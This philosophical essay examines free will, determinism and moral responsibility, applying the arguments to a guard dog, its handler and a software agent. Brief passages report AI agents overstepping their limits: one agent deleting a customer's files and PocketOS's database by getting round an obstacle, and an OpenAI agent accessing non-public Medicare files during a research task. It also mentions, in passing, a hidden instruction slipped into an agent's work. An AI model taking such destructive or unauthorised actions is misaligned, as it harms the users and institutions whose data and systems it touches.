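Premise 5 has needed repair. *How to Make Beta Better* recounts that van Inwagen had to revise what he meant by having no choice after the philosopher Thomas McKay and a colleague found a counterexample. Suppose the handler has a coin in his pocket and never tosses it. He can't control how a toss lands, so nothing he could have done *would* have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. The original rules implied that he had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, but he did, because he could have tossed it. The usual repair is to ask what *might* have happened.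 Since a toss might have come up heads, he did have a choice about its not landing heads, and the counterexample fails. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* points out that the premises now claim more, which makes them easier to deny.

Compatibilists can still reject premise 5 by taking "able" to mean that someone would do a thing if he chose to. The handler would have kept the dog in if he had chosen to, so in that sense he had a choice about letting it loose. But he would have failed if he had chosen to change the laws of nature or what the dinosaurs did, so he had no choice about those. On this reading premises 1 to 4 are true and the conclusion is false, so premise 5 must be false. Incompatibilists answer that "able" doesn't mean this. A man terrified of dogs may be unable to stroke one because he can't choose to, even if he would stroke it if he did choose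 to.

David Lewis attacked premise 4 instead. If determinism is true, the handler would have kept the dog in only if something earlier had been different, perhaps a tiny event that the actual laws forbid. But the handler wouldn't have *caused* that event. Lewis found it incredible that people could break laws of nature, but not that they could do things they would have done only if a law had been broken. Hausmann (2018), in *Some Free Thinking about 'Thinking about Free Will'*, doubts premise 3, that the past is fixed. *van Inwagen on Free Will* objects more generally that van Inwagen's evidence for a crucial premise equally supports weaker premises that a compatibilist could accept.

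So the argument is not a proof, but compatibilists can escape it only by letting something about the past or the laws vary when they ask what the handler could have done. Anyone who thinks blame depends on what he could have done with the past and the laws held fixed has good reason to care whether determinism is true. The argument also applies beyond human beings, because none of its premises is about reason or morality. If the argument works and the world is deterministic, the handler had no more choice than his dog or a program.

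### Settling what happens

Incompatibilists often start from fairness, since it seems unfair to blame someone for what he couldn't avoid. Helen Steward, a British philosopher, starts from action instead. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that nothing in a deterministic world could act at all, a view she calls agency incompatibilism. If she is right, nothing in such a world could be responsible for its actions either.

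Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, describes an action as an agent settling, at the time of acting, what happens to part of its body. On this account, if the past and the laws of nature had already settled every detail, the agent would have nothing left to settle, and what happened would not be an action. In *The Philosophers' Magazine*, she borrows the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus's distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because in the right conditions it can't do anything else. A woman who can raise her arm has a two-way power, because she can also leave it where it is.

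Steward thinks that many animals have two-way powers. A dog, for example, can run after a stick or stop to urinate first. She also describes a jumping spider, Portia, that two researchers watched in the Australian rainforest. After failing in several attempts to lure another spider from the centre of its web, Portia disappeared for about an hour, appeared on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. Instinct gave Portia the goal of eating spiders, but Steward argues that Portia settled how to reach it.

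Instinct may sometimes leave an animal no choice about *whether* to do something. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to resist stalking it. Still, Steward says, the cat can go round an obstacle on either side, move a little faster or slower, and pounce sooner or later. Likewise, the guard dog may have been bound to bite the visitor but still have settled exactly when its jaws closed. Clarke points out in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that Steward's view is demanding, because it requires every instance of activity, even a cow's or a spider's, to unfold indeterministically from start to finish.

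The main rival is the causal theory of action, which says that a movement is an action if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. On this theory, actions could occur in a deterministic world. Steward objects that nobody has explained what the right way is. Suppose a builder wants to drop a plank on someone, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and the plank falls. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the plank on purpose. Steward also doubts that every action has such causes. People pace and fiddle with things for no particular reason, and it may be more obvious that an animal is acting than that it has beliefs.

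These are real difficulties for the causal theory, but they don't show that actions must be undetermined. A judge's ruling can settle a case even if everyone who knew the judge predicted it. Similarly, a compatibilist can say that the cat settles its route even if earlier events determined which route it would choose. Steward replies that people don't ordinarily think of agents this way. Even very young infants treat some things as sources of their own motion, and research by Shaun Nichols suggests that people credit agents, but not inanimate objects, with the power either to do something or not to do it. She argues that this way of thinking probably evolved because it is useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that it is true.

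The last step is weak because treating a cat differently from a stone would be useful even in a deterministic world. A cat has goals and is much harder to predict. Our ancestors would have gained nothing more from this distinction if the cat's route were physically open.

### Why a cat acts and a computer does not

Steward puts humans and the more complex animals on one side of a divide, and vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and computers on the other, though she allows that it may be more of a spectrum. This is unusual because many philosophers either treat humans as the only exception to a deterministic nature or treat humans, animals and machines as different kinds of mechanism. On her view a spider can be an agent, but a deterministic computer isn't one, however intelligent its output. If the software agent that deleted the customer's files was deterministic, then on her view it did no wrong,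 because it didn't act.

Her case against computers rests on more than determinism. When a computer opens a program, she says, events in some of its parts cause changes in others, and citing the computer as a whole adds nothing to the explanation. But she holds that an animal can affect its own neurons and muscles in a way that isn't just some of its parts affecting others.

Steward defends this with an argument about coincidence. Aristotle described a man who goes to a well just as ruffians arrive, and they kill him. There may be a full explanation of why he was there and another of why the ruffians were there, but no explanation of why they were all there *together*. Typing a paragraph also requires many things to happen together. The fingers have to reach the right keys, the eyes have to stay on the screen and the typist has to remain upright. But Steward says we can't accept that this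 is a coincidence, and tracing each event back to earlier events in the brain only replaces one huge coincidence with another. She concludes that something at a higher level must coordinate the parts, and that the whole animal is at the top of the hierarchy.

Steward is right that coordination needs explaining. But a computer's operating system also runs thousands of processes in the right order, and nobody thinks it needs a power beyond those of its parts. She could answer that the engineers' design explains the computer's coordination. Evolution and learning seem to explain an animal's coordination in much the same way, though, so it is hard to see why the animal needs an irreducible power and the computer doesn't.

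Another objection is that we know that animals act, but we don't know that determinism is false. If action were incompatible with determinism, we could apparently refute determinism by watching a cat, without doing any physics. Steward largely accepts this. She argues that determinism is a claim about *all* the facts, including biological and economic ones, and that the idea that physics fixes the rest depends on a controversial philosophical theory. But she admits that physicists might one day show that the universe is entirely deterministic, and says that she would then withdraw her claim that action requires an open future. This concession is sensible, but it suggests that she is less sure of that claim than she is that cats act.

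### Agents that nobody should blame

Steward agrees with the usual view that humans are the only morally responsible animals. Agency is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. A cat that kills a goldfish acts, but it lacks the understanding that blame requires, and it may also lack enough freedom from instinct. These limits, rather than determinism, exempt it from blame.

The alternatives that make the cat an agent also have little to do with blame. John Martin Fischer and Derk Pereboom argue that an alternative matters to responsibility only if it helps to explain why the agent is responsible, for example because the agent could have avoided blame by taking it. The dog could not have avoided blame by biting the visitor's left arm instead of his right. Steward grants that the alternatives she describes fail this test, but says they matter because without them there would be no agent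 to hold responsible.

She treats Harry Frankfurt's examples in the same way. She would say that if the hidden device had forced the apprentice to leave the gate open, leaving it open would not have been his action. So he did have the alternative of not performing that action.

Steward also accepts that a parent might be unable to refrain from running into a burning house to save her children, and might still deserve praise. The parent only needs some choice in how she does it, such as which door she uses. Steward is agnostic about whether people must also have created their own values, but leans towards the compatibilists, since everyone gets their values from somewhere. So even if she is right that agency needs an open future, the openness she requires does little to explain why a person deserves blame and a dog doesn't.

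### Johnson's mysterious freedom

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that an action needs an "intending to act" as well as beliefs and desires, and that the intending comes from the agent's freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both see a gun at hand, but only John picks it up and shoots her. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and that the difference is connected to their freedom. She concedes that this makes human behaviour somewhat mysterious, but holds that morality and accountability are coherent only because of this "mysterious, non-deterministic aspect" of moral agency.

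Johnson acknowledges that some computers may be non-deterministic too. She mentions neural networks, which learn to behave in ways their programmers can't follow, though that alone doesn't make them undetermined. She allows that such computers may be "free" in some sense, though not in the way humans are. More cautiously, she adds that we can't know whether their indeterminism is like ours in the morally relevant respect, but we do know that humans and computers have different kinds of bodies.

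If we have no way of knowing, we can't conclude that computers lack the morally relevant kind of indeterminism. Yet Johnson concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. She has other grounds for this, including that people design computers, but her remarks about indeterminism support only agnosticism. The same problem arises for animals. Johnson traces the traditional idea of action to Descartes, who thought animals were as mechanical as clocks, whereas Steward thinks a cat's movements are as undetermined as a person's. If the relevant freedom is mysterious, it is unclear how anyone could find out whether Descartes or Steward is right about the cat.

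Behdadi and Munthe point out that Johnson seems to assume both that moral agency requires libertarian free will and that humans have it, which leaves her account of human agency open to the standard objections to libertarianism. They add that if humans have a mysterious non-deterministic aspect, engineers might be able to build it into a machine. Johnson could reply that no one knows how to build something no one understands, but this practical obstacle doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

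The case of John and Jack also illustrates one of those standard objections. If their beliefs and desires were exactly the same, nothing in Johnson's description explains why John fired and Jack did not, so John may just have been unlucky.

### Replaying the moment of choice

Van Inwagen, though an incompatibilist himself, gave this worry its best-known form. Alice has strong reasons both to tell the truth and to lie, and she tells the truth. Suppose that nothing before the choice determined it, and that God then winds the universe back to exactly how it was just before the choice and lets it run again, a thousand times. Alice tells the truth in some replays and lies in others. *The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss 2022) explains that van Inwagen expects the proportion of replays in which she tells the truth to settle at some number, such as 30%. Anyone about to watch the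 next replay would then think that Alice had a 30% chance of telling the truth, and that what she did would be a matter of chance. The same would apply to the original choice, since it was no different from the replays.

The objection doesn't depend on the proportion settling down, which some critics say we have no reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sets out a version without replays. If Alice's choice was undetermined, there is a possible world exactly like ours up to the moment of choice in which she lies. Nothing about her or anything else before that moment explains the difference, so it is just luck, and she can't be responsible for it.

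Christopher Franklin argues that something about Alice does account for her choice. If she tells the truth, her wish to be honest made that choice more probable and helped to cause it. If she lies, the advantages of lying made that choice more probable and helped to cause it. This explains why either choice would be reasonable and her own. It doesn't obviously explain why she made one instead of the other, since her wish to be honest would be just as strong if the same moment were replayed and she lied.

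Alfred Mele suggests that children could start with a little responsibility and gain more as they grow up. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if there was a chance that he would snatch it. His early choices shape his character, which makes some later choices more likely than others. This account fits the way parents treat children, and it makes luck seem less troubling in any one choice. But a compatibilist could tell the same story about a boy whose choices were all determined.

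### Trying to do both

The American philosopher Robert Kane accepts that a free act can be determined. Even if Martin Luther's character made it impossible for him to recant, he could still be responsible for refusing, provided that earlier undetermined choices had helped to form that character. Kane calls such choices self-forming.

Suppose the handler is leaving work and remembers that he hasn't latched the gate. He thinks he ought to go back, but he wants to catch his bus. On Kane's account, he makes an effort to resist temptation, and the strength of that effort is indeterminate, much as a particle may lack an exact position and an exact momentum. His choice is therefore undetermined. Whichever choice he makes, he must make it for a reason and without compulsion. In choosing, he makes that reason the one he most wants to act on.

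Kane replies to the luck objection with the example of a man who tries to smash a glass tabletop. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, the man may well be responsible if it does, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. By the same reasoning, the handler may well be responsible if he goes back to the gate. To explain how he could also be responsible if he catches his bus, Kane later proposed that people in such conflicts make two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so that whichever the handler chooses, he succeeds in something he was trying to do.

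The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that this works. People often try to decide *whether* to do something, but it is less clear what it would mean to try to make one particular decision, and it seems irrational to try to make two incompatible ones. A deeper problem is that Kane has to explain what makes the handler's two efforts free, since the man who breaks the tabletop is responsible partly because he was free when he swung at it. Kane says that earlier free choices influenced the handler's efforts, but this can't be true of the first such efforts in a person's life.

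Kane shows that people can be responsible for outcomes that depend on chance. A poacher who shoots at a protected bird with a one-in-ten chance of hitting it, and hits it, can't excuse himself by saying he was likely to miss. But in this example chance enters after he decides to shoot, and the luck objection is about chance in the decision itself.

### The agent as a cause

Agent-causal libertarians object to theories like Kane's that if reasons and efforts only make each choice probable, nothing settles which choice is made. They hold that the agent settles it, and that the agent's causing a choice can't be reduced to events inside the agent causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Steward among them, though she describes the agent's influence as a whole animal's control of its parts rather than as the first step in a chain of events.

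In the encyclopedia's example, Leo is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. On one version of the theory, his reasons for each option give it some probability, but neither decision can happen unless Leo himself causes it. So if he tells the truth, both Leo and his reasons caused the decision.

Critics then replay the moment again. In some replays Leo causes a decision to tell the truth, in others he causes a decision to lie, and nothing beforehand explains the difference. The agent-causal theorist answers that the difference isn't *just* luck, because it is a difference in how Leo uses his free will. This is a good answer if Leo exercises free will by causing a decision. But that was the point in dispute, and the theory doesn't explain any further what Leo does when he exercises free will.

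Many philosophers find it strange that a person could cause something without any event in the person causing it. Some recent defenders of this idea reply that this happens everywhere, because things such as water and stones, not only events, are basic causes in nature. That makes agents less peculiar, but an electron might then also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and nobody thinks electrons are free. The encyclopedia suggests that free agents may be different because they act for purposes, which is similar to what compatibilists have long said.

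Van Inwagen concludes that free will is a mystery. He sees good arguments both that it is incompatible with determinism and that it is incompatible with indeterminism, and he doesn't think anyone has found a convincing flaw in either set. He still believes people have free will, because he thinks we have good reason to believe they are sometimes morally responsible. Others find it more reasonable to withhold judgement about responsibility until there is evidence of the right kind of indeterminism.

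### Would a random element free a machine?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing discussed a computer with a random element, whose instructions might include throwing a die, or doing something equivalent electronically, and storing the result. He noted that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, but said he would not use the phrase himself. He also pointed out that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine without one can look much the same if it uses the digits of pi instead.

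In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain would have to *appear* to have free will. One way to achieve this, he said, would be to make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He thought this was unnecessary, since a machine can easily look random to people who don't know how it works. He also considered that people might really have free will without their behaviour revealing it, in which case even a perfect imitation of a person might be a sham.

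Basing a program's choices on the digits of pi would not give it the open future that libertarians require, because the digits are fixed. Basing them on the decay of radium might, if the decay is truly undetermined. But as we have already seen, a software agent has *less* control if it deletes a folder only when a decay counter shows an even number. Whether the folder is deleted is then open, but the program doesn't settle it in any sense that a libertarian would recognise.

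Kane's theory would require the openness to come from the agent's own conflict. Engineers could try to build this by giving the software agent two processes, one working to finish tidying the folder and the other to protect any file that could be the only copy, with radioactive decay adding a little noise to both. Whichever process won, the program would have a reason for what it did, and it would have been working towards that result. This structure doesn't require neurons. But even if the noise were as random as anything in nature, Kane would still want to know whether the program really wanted anything, believed that it ought to protect the files, and made an effort to do so.

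Many people would feel that this machine was only rolling dice in a more complicated way. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians have the same problem with human beings, because they can't plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would count as free. If he is right, a libertarian who dismisses the noisy program needs to explain why similar noise in the customer's brain would make her free.

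An agent-causal libertarian's explanation is that the customer causes her decisions and the program doesn't. But engineers couldn't give a program this power by adding a component, because the component would be one more part acting on other parts, and the theory requires the whole agent to be the cause. The theory also offers no way to test whether an existing machine or a dog has this power. Leo's choices would show the same pattern over a thousand replays whether he caused them or chance did.

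## The view that no one deserves blame, and the special case of designed agents

Free-will sceptics agree with libertarians that nobody could deserve blame in a deterministic world, and with many compatibilists that chance would not help. They conclude that nobody deserves blame at all. If they are right, the handler who left the gate unlatched no more deserves to suffer than the guard dog that bit someone, and the engineers no more deserve to suffer than their software agent. One of the best-known arguments for this view uses stories about a man whom other people secretly designed. Machines really have designers, so the stories also raise the question of whether design could excuse a machine even if determinism excuses nobody.

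### Choosing what one is like

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can be "truly" responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. By true responsibility he means the kind that would make sense of the idea that it could be just to punish some people with eternal torment in hell and reward others with eternal bliss in heaven. He points out that many atheists think people are responsible in this way.

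Suppose the handler left the gate unlatched because he cared more about catching his bus than about strangers. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. When the handler acts for a reason, what he does depends on what he is like mentally, including his values and preferences.
2. So to be truly responsible for what he does, he must be truly responsible for what he is like, at least in the respects that matter.
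3. To be truly responsible for that, he must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. He could make such a choice only if he already had some principles to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, he must be truly responsible for those principles, so he must have chosen them as well, using still earlier principles.
6. This series never ends, so nobody can complete it, and nobody is truly responsible for anything.

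The handler could still resolve to be more careful, and manage it. But his wish to change, and how well he succeeded, would come from his genes and past experience. If some of it came from chance instead, he would be no more responsible for what he is like. Galen Strawson finds it absurd to suppose that random factors, for which nobody is responsible, could add to that responsibility.

Rowlands used a similar regress to argue that reflecting on one's motives doesn't give one control over them. The argument applies to software too, even to a program that can rewrite its own instructions and so may seem to come closer to creating itself than any human being has. The program would have to choose the new instructions by standards it already had, and its engineers or its training supplied those.

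Critics can most easily resist the second step, that someone must be responsible for his character before he can be responsible for what he does. Galen Strawson admits that people are also strongly inclined to think that being fully aware of oneself as an agent facing a choice is enough for responsibility. He imagines someone on her way to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note, who meets a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. What she does next seems entirely up to her, and would still seem so if she believed in determinism. Strawson thinks this experience explains why people can't give up their belief in true responsibility, but he doesn't think it shows that the belief is correct.

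Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense both supports and contradicts the idea that people must have created themselves to be responsible. This seems right, since people often soften towards a violent man when they learn about his childhood, but praise a kind woman without asking whether she chose to be kind. Strawson's argument is therefore more convincing as a case against anyone deserving hell than against anyone deserving an ordinary reproach. Even if awareness of facing a choice were enough to deserve praise or blame, the guard dog probably wouldn't qualify, and nobody knows whether the software agent would.

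### Professor Plum

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that responsible agents would have to create themselves. *Hard Times for Hard Incompatibilism* summarises his position, hard incompatibilism, as the view that, whether or not determinism is true, people lack free will because of causal factors beyond their control.

Pereboom thinks undetermined decisions face the luck objection unless agents have the special causal power that agent-causal libertarians describe. He accepts that this power would be enough for desert, but doubts that it fits what physics has found. Suppose the laws of physics give each movement of the handler's hand a certain probability. If the handler has a separate power to cause his own decisions, we would expect his movements to depart from those probabilities sometimes, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if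 they never did. This casts doubt on the power but doesn't refute it, since nobody has measured human decisions precisely enough to look for such departures.

Pereboom argues against compatibilism with four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every story, Plum meets the conditions compatibilists usually set. He has no irresistible urge to kill, he approves of the desire he acts on, and his thinking responds to reasons, so he would have spared White if the reasons had been different enough.

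- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a technology like radio. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. In an earlier version, which Mickelson quotes, the neuroscientists also created Plum.
- **Case 2.** Nobody interferes on the day. Instead, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that his circumstances would one day lead him to kill White.
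- **Case 3.** There are no neuroscientists. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in the same selfish way, when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4.** Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature lead him to reason selfishly and kill White.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that programming Plum in advance makes no difference. According to Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Pereboom thinks it irrelevant whether the programming happens a few seconds or forty years before the killing. Pereboom also sees no important difference between programming a child and training him rigorously enough, or between that training and the ordinary causes that shape people in a deterministic world. So if Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, he isn't responsible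 in Case 4. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.

Mickelson treats this explanation as a separate step in the argument. Someone could agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists program him, but think that the neuroscientists' involvement, not determinism, excuses him.

Compatibilists have two kinds of reply, which the philosopher Michael McKenna calls hard-line and soft-line. Hard-liners say that the manipulated Plum may be responsible after all. They can argue in reverse that an ordinary man in a deterministic world may well be responsible for murder, that none of the differences between the stories affects responsibility, and that Plum may therefore be responsible even when someone presses a button. Which version is more convincing depends on whether one is more confident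 that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible or that the ordinary murderer is, and one can't decide that from the stories alone.

Soft-liners say that manipulation excuses Plum in a way that determinism alone would not. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues this about Case 1 because the button interferes with Plum's agency itself. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that manipulation masks Plum's rational abilities, just as thick packing can stop a dropped glass from breaking although the glass is still fragile. But a reply that covers only the button does not explain the case in which Plum is programmed, and a designed machine is more like the programmed Plum than the one controlled by a button.

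### The program, the dog and the wolf

When the software agent deleted the customer's files, nobody was interfering with it. Engineers had shaped its aims beforehand, and the deletion resulted from its own processing, much as the murder results from Plum's reasoning in Case 2. One difference is that the neuroscientists wanted White dead, whereas no engineer wanted the files deleted. If an intruder had slipped a hidden instruction into the agent's work halfway through, that would be like pressing the button.

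The guard dog resembles Plum in two of the cases. Its breeders chose its ancestors for their wariness of strangers, which is similar to programming Plum at the start of his life, and its handler trained it from a puppy, as Plum's community trained him. Balogh (2019) quotes John Sullins as saying that "we can comfortably call domesticated dogs a technology", provided that technology means manipulating nature for human ends. A wolf that bit the visitor would be more like the ordinary Plum.

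In Pereboom's view, none of these differences affects what anyone deserves. But if being designed is itself an excuse, the dog and the software agent have an excuse that the wolf and the handler lack. The dog may not need it, since most philosophers already exempt dogs from blame because they lack moral understanding. The excuse would matter most for a future machine that understood right and wrong as well as its engineers did.

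### Does design make the difference?

We can test this by removing the designer from the stories and keeping everything else the same. Gudmunsen discusses Alfred Mele's example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves hard work, and Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean hires scientists to give Ann's values to Beth without Beth's knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work and fully approves of her new life. Many people feel that the new Beth isn't responsible for how she lives, though Ann is.

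Now suppose there are no scientists, and Beth happens to pass through an electrical field that changes her in the same way. Mele thinks this makes no difference to her responsibility. If he is right, the sudden loss of her old values undermines it, whether or not anyone planned the change. This reason doesn't apply to a newly built machine, which has no old values to lose.

Mele's other example avoids this complication. Diana knows everything about her deterministic world. She assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later after careful thought. Mele has said that Ernie isn't responsible, but he expects compatibilists to disagree. John Martin Fischer says Ernie is responsible, because the same zygote could have come about without anyone planning Ernie's future, and Ernie's thinking would have been exactly the same.

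We can also keep the designer and remove determinism. Suppose Diana's world contains some chance, so the best she can do is make Ernie ninety per cent likely to act as she wants, and he does. Readers who thought she had taken away his responsibility would probably still think so. Their reaction therefore can't depend on determinism alone, although Pereboom's explanation might suggest that it does. Pereboom could reply that chance doesn't make Ernie responsible either, but his examples would then depend on his separate argument against chance.

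A simpler explanation is that a designer gives us somebody else to blame. The neuroscientists who programmed Plum are murderers, and we are naturally angrier with them than with him, but that doesn't make him innocent. If a gang leader raises a boy to kill, the leader is guilty of what the boy grows up to do, but the grown man may be guilty too. The stories are therefore better evidence that designers are responsible than that the people they design are blameless.

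### Machines as products of human decisions

Deborah Johnson's other reason for denying that computers can be moral agents is that they remain products of human decisions, however independently they come to behave. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf consider a program that can rewrite every rule governing its behaviour and is capable of something like learning and intention in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (2008). They argue that even if such a program met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, its designer would still have a strong moral responsibility for it.

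The designer is plausibly responsible, having chosen to release a program that could change so much. But this doesn't show that the program has no responsibility. When two burglars steal a safe together, one's guilt doesn't reduce the other's.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make the stronger claim that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because they work within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. They argue that full autonomy requires still more, including the ability to examine one's own values and change them. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because outsiders imposed the systems' "values" through training and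 feedback, and the systems can't revise them. They don't rule out a limited kind of moral agency in future machines.

The contrast with the bacterium is doubtful. Evolution gave the bacterium its goal, and the bacterium can't revise it any more than a program can. If working towards a goal that came from elsewhere counts as agency for the bacterium, it is unclear why it shouldn't for the program. Current systems are also less rigid than the contrast suggests. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database got round an obstacle in a way nobody had programmed.

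The comparison with oppression is more helpful, but it supports a different conclusion. Someone whose upbringing taught him to despise outsiders is still an agent, and he may still be wrong to attack them. We want to know whether he can come to see that his upbringing misled him, and we could ask the same about a machine, whoever gave it its values. A guard dog would do badly on this test, but not because it was designed, since a wolf, which nobody designed, would do badly too.

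### Genes and upbringing

Writers on machine ethics often answer the argument from design by pointing out that people didn't choose their genes or their upbringing either. If having an outside source for one's character rules out moral agency, then humans aren't moral agents. Gudmunsen lists Thomas Powers among those who give this answer, and Floridi and Sanders give it too.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who think that design rules out responsibility, reply that the *kind* of outside influence matters. They accept that someone can be autonomous in a deterministic world if her choices come from goals and values that are authentically hers. They think a designed machine's goals are no more its own than a manipulated person's are. But Ernie's goals seem to be his in every way except that they came from Diana, so Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain what makes goals authentic.

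Gudmunsen argues that an agent isn't responsible for an action if *another agent's* action is the causal source of that action. The causal source is the cause whose presence or absence most reliably matches the presence or absence of the action across many different circumstances. Suppose a woman decides to go home. Her decision is the source of her going home if she would have stayed out had she decided to, but not if a determined kidnapper would have taken her home whatever she decided.

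On this account, parents don't usually undermine their children's responsibility. They decide to have a child but don't select its genes, and most of what they teach is less closely connected to the child's later actions than the child's own thinking is. Designers have much more control over what their products do. A company making golf balls for use on the moon, where gravity is weaker, would choose a heavier material so that the ball still worked as intended. Because designers adjust a product to keep its function, Gudmunsen thinks their choices are normally the source of what it does. He concludes that no existing artificial system is responsible for its actions.

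The guard dog is harder to classify. Gudmunsen says that breeders designed dogs, though perhaps only as a borderline case, but also that the causal source of most animal behaviour is evolution, which isn't an agent. Whether this condition excuses the dog would therefore depend on why it bit the visitor. If it bit him because people had bred and trained it to attack strangers, those people would be the source of the bite. If it bit because he had trodden on its sore paw, the source would be evolution, and the condition would not excuse the dog.

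Gudmunsen accepts that, on this account, the Beth whom the scientists changed isn't responsible for her new way of life, but the Beth whom the electrical field changed can be. The two women have the same values and think in the same way, so it is hard to see how only one of them could deserve praise or blame. The difference makes more sense if it concerns the scientists, who owe Beth an apology, while no one owes her one for a change caused by an electrical field.

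Even on this account, design does not permanently rule out responsibility. Gudmunsen suggests that engineers could let artificial agents evolve, so that natural selection among programs, rather than the engineers, would be the source of the agents' actions. In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories constrain the designer more than others. Hard-liners presumably require only that a machine have the right abilities now, whereas those who care about its history will also ask how it got them.

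### What scepticism leaves in place

Even if nobody deserves blame, people can still protect themselves, change each other's behaviour and make up after a quarrel. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports that Pereboom wants responsibility to serve these aims, and that he thinks sorrow and disappointment could serve many of the purposes that resentment serves now. The builder could tell the handler that he had let everyone down, and ask what he would do differently, without believing that the handler deserved to suffer.

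Pereboom and the philosopher Gregg Caruso propose treating dangerous people on the model of quarantine. A traveller who catches a deadly infectious disease has done nothing wrong, but a health authority may isolate her to protect others. It may not restrict her more than safety requires, and it owes her decent conditions and help to recover. It should also try to stop the disease from spreading in the first place. Pereboom and Caruso apply the same rules to violent criminals. They would detain some of them, impose no more suffering than protection requires, try to rehabilitate them, and do more to address causes of crime such as poverty.

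Critics worry that quarantine would allow a state to lock up people who are dangerous but have committed no crime. Pereboom and Caruso can reply that liberty is valuable and violence is hard to predict, but the worry remains because quarantine doesn't depend on guilt. This is less troubling with dogs and software. Few people object to muzzling an aggressive dog before it has bitten anyone.

Under this model, the guard dog should face the mildest measure that would keep visitors safe. If a muzzle and a locked gate were enough, killing the dog would be unjustified, however bad the bite. The handler would also owe it exercise and company while he retrained it. To prevent other bites, the builder might stop using half-trained dogs or tell visitors to telephone first.

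Quarantine would work slightly differently for the software agent, because a firm may run thousands of copies of it at once. Isolating one infected traveller works because the disease is in her body, but shutting down the copy that deleted the files would leave the same tendency in all the others. The firm would have to take away every copy's permission to delete live files until it had fixed the fault. If the agent can't suffer, the rule about using the mildest measure would protect the customers who rely on the agent, not the agent itself.

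*Hard Times for Hard Incompatibilism* notes that Caruso bases his model on Pereboom's view of free will. A compatibilist could still apply the model to dogs and programs, since restraining them doesn't require denying that people deserve punishment.

Gogoshin also describes evidence from the sceptic Bruce Waller that blame can reduce safety. In Toyota's early factories, managers fired workers for mistakes, so workers hid small problems until they became big ones. The company later began to treat reports of mistakes as useful and look for causes in the system, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. Toyota changed other things at the same time, including how much managers listened to workers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from dropping blame. But it is plausible that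 dropping blame helped, and this explanation doesn't depend on whether the workers could have deserved blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a drill injures someone, we can usually blame the operator for misusing it or the manufacturer for making it badly. Matthias thought this was fair only if the person we blame could know and influence what the machine would do. When a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. If the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a "responsibility gap". Gogoshin quotes his warning that the gap threatens "the moral framework of society".

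A case from 2026 shows how much of this depends on what we are blaming people for. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. It was carrying out a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The public learned of the breach in September, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious that the company had taken months to disclose it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports on emails and text messages that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

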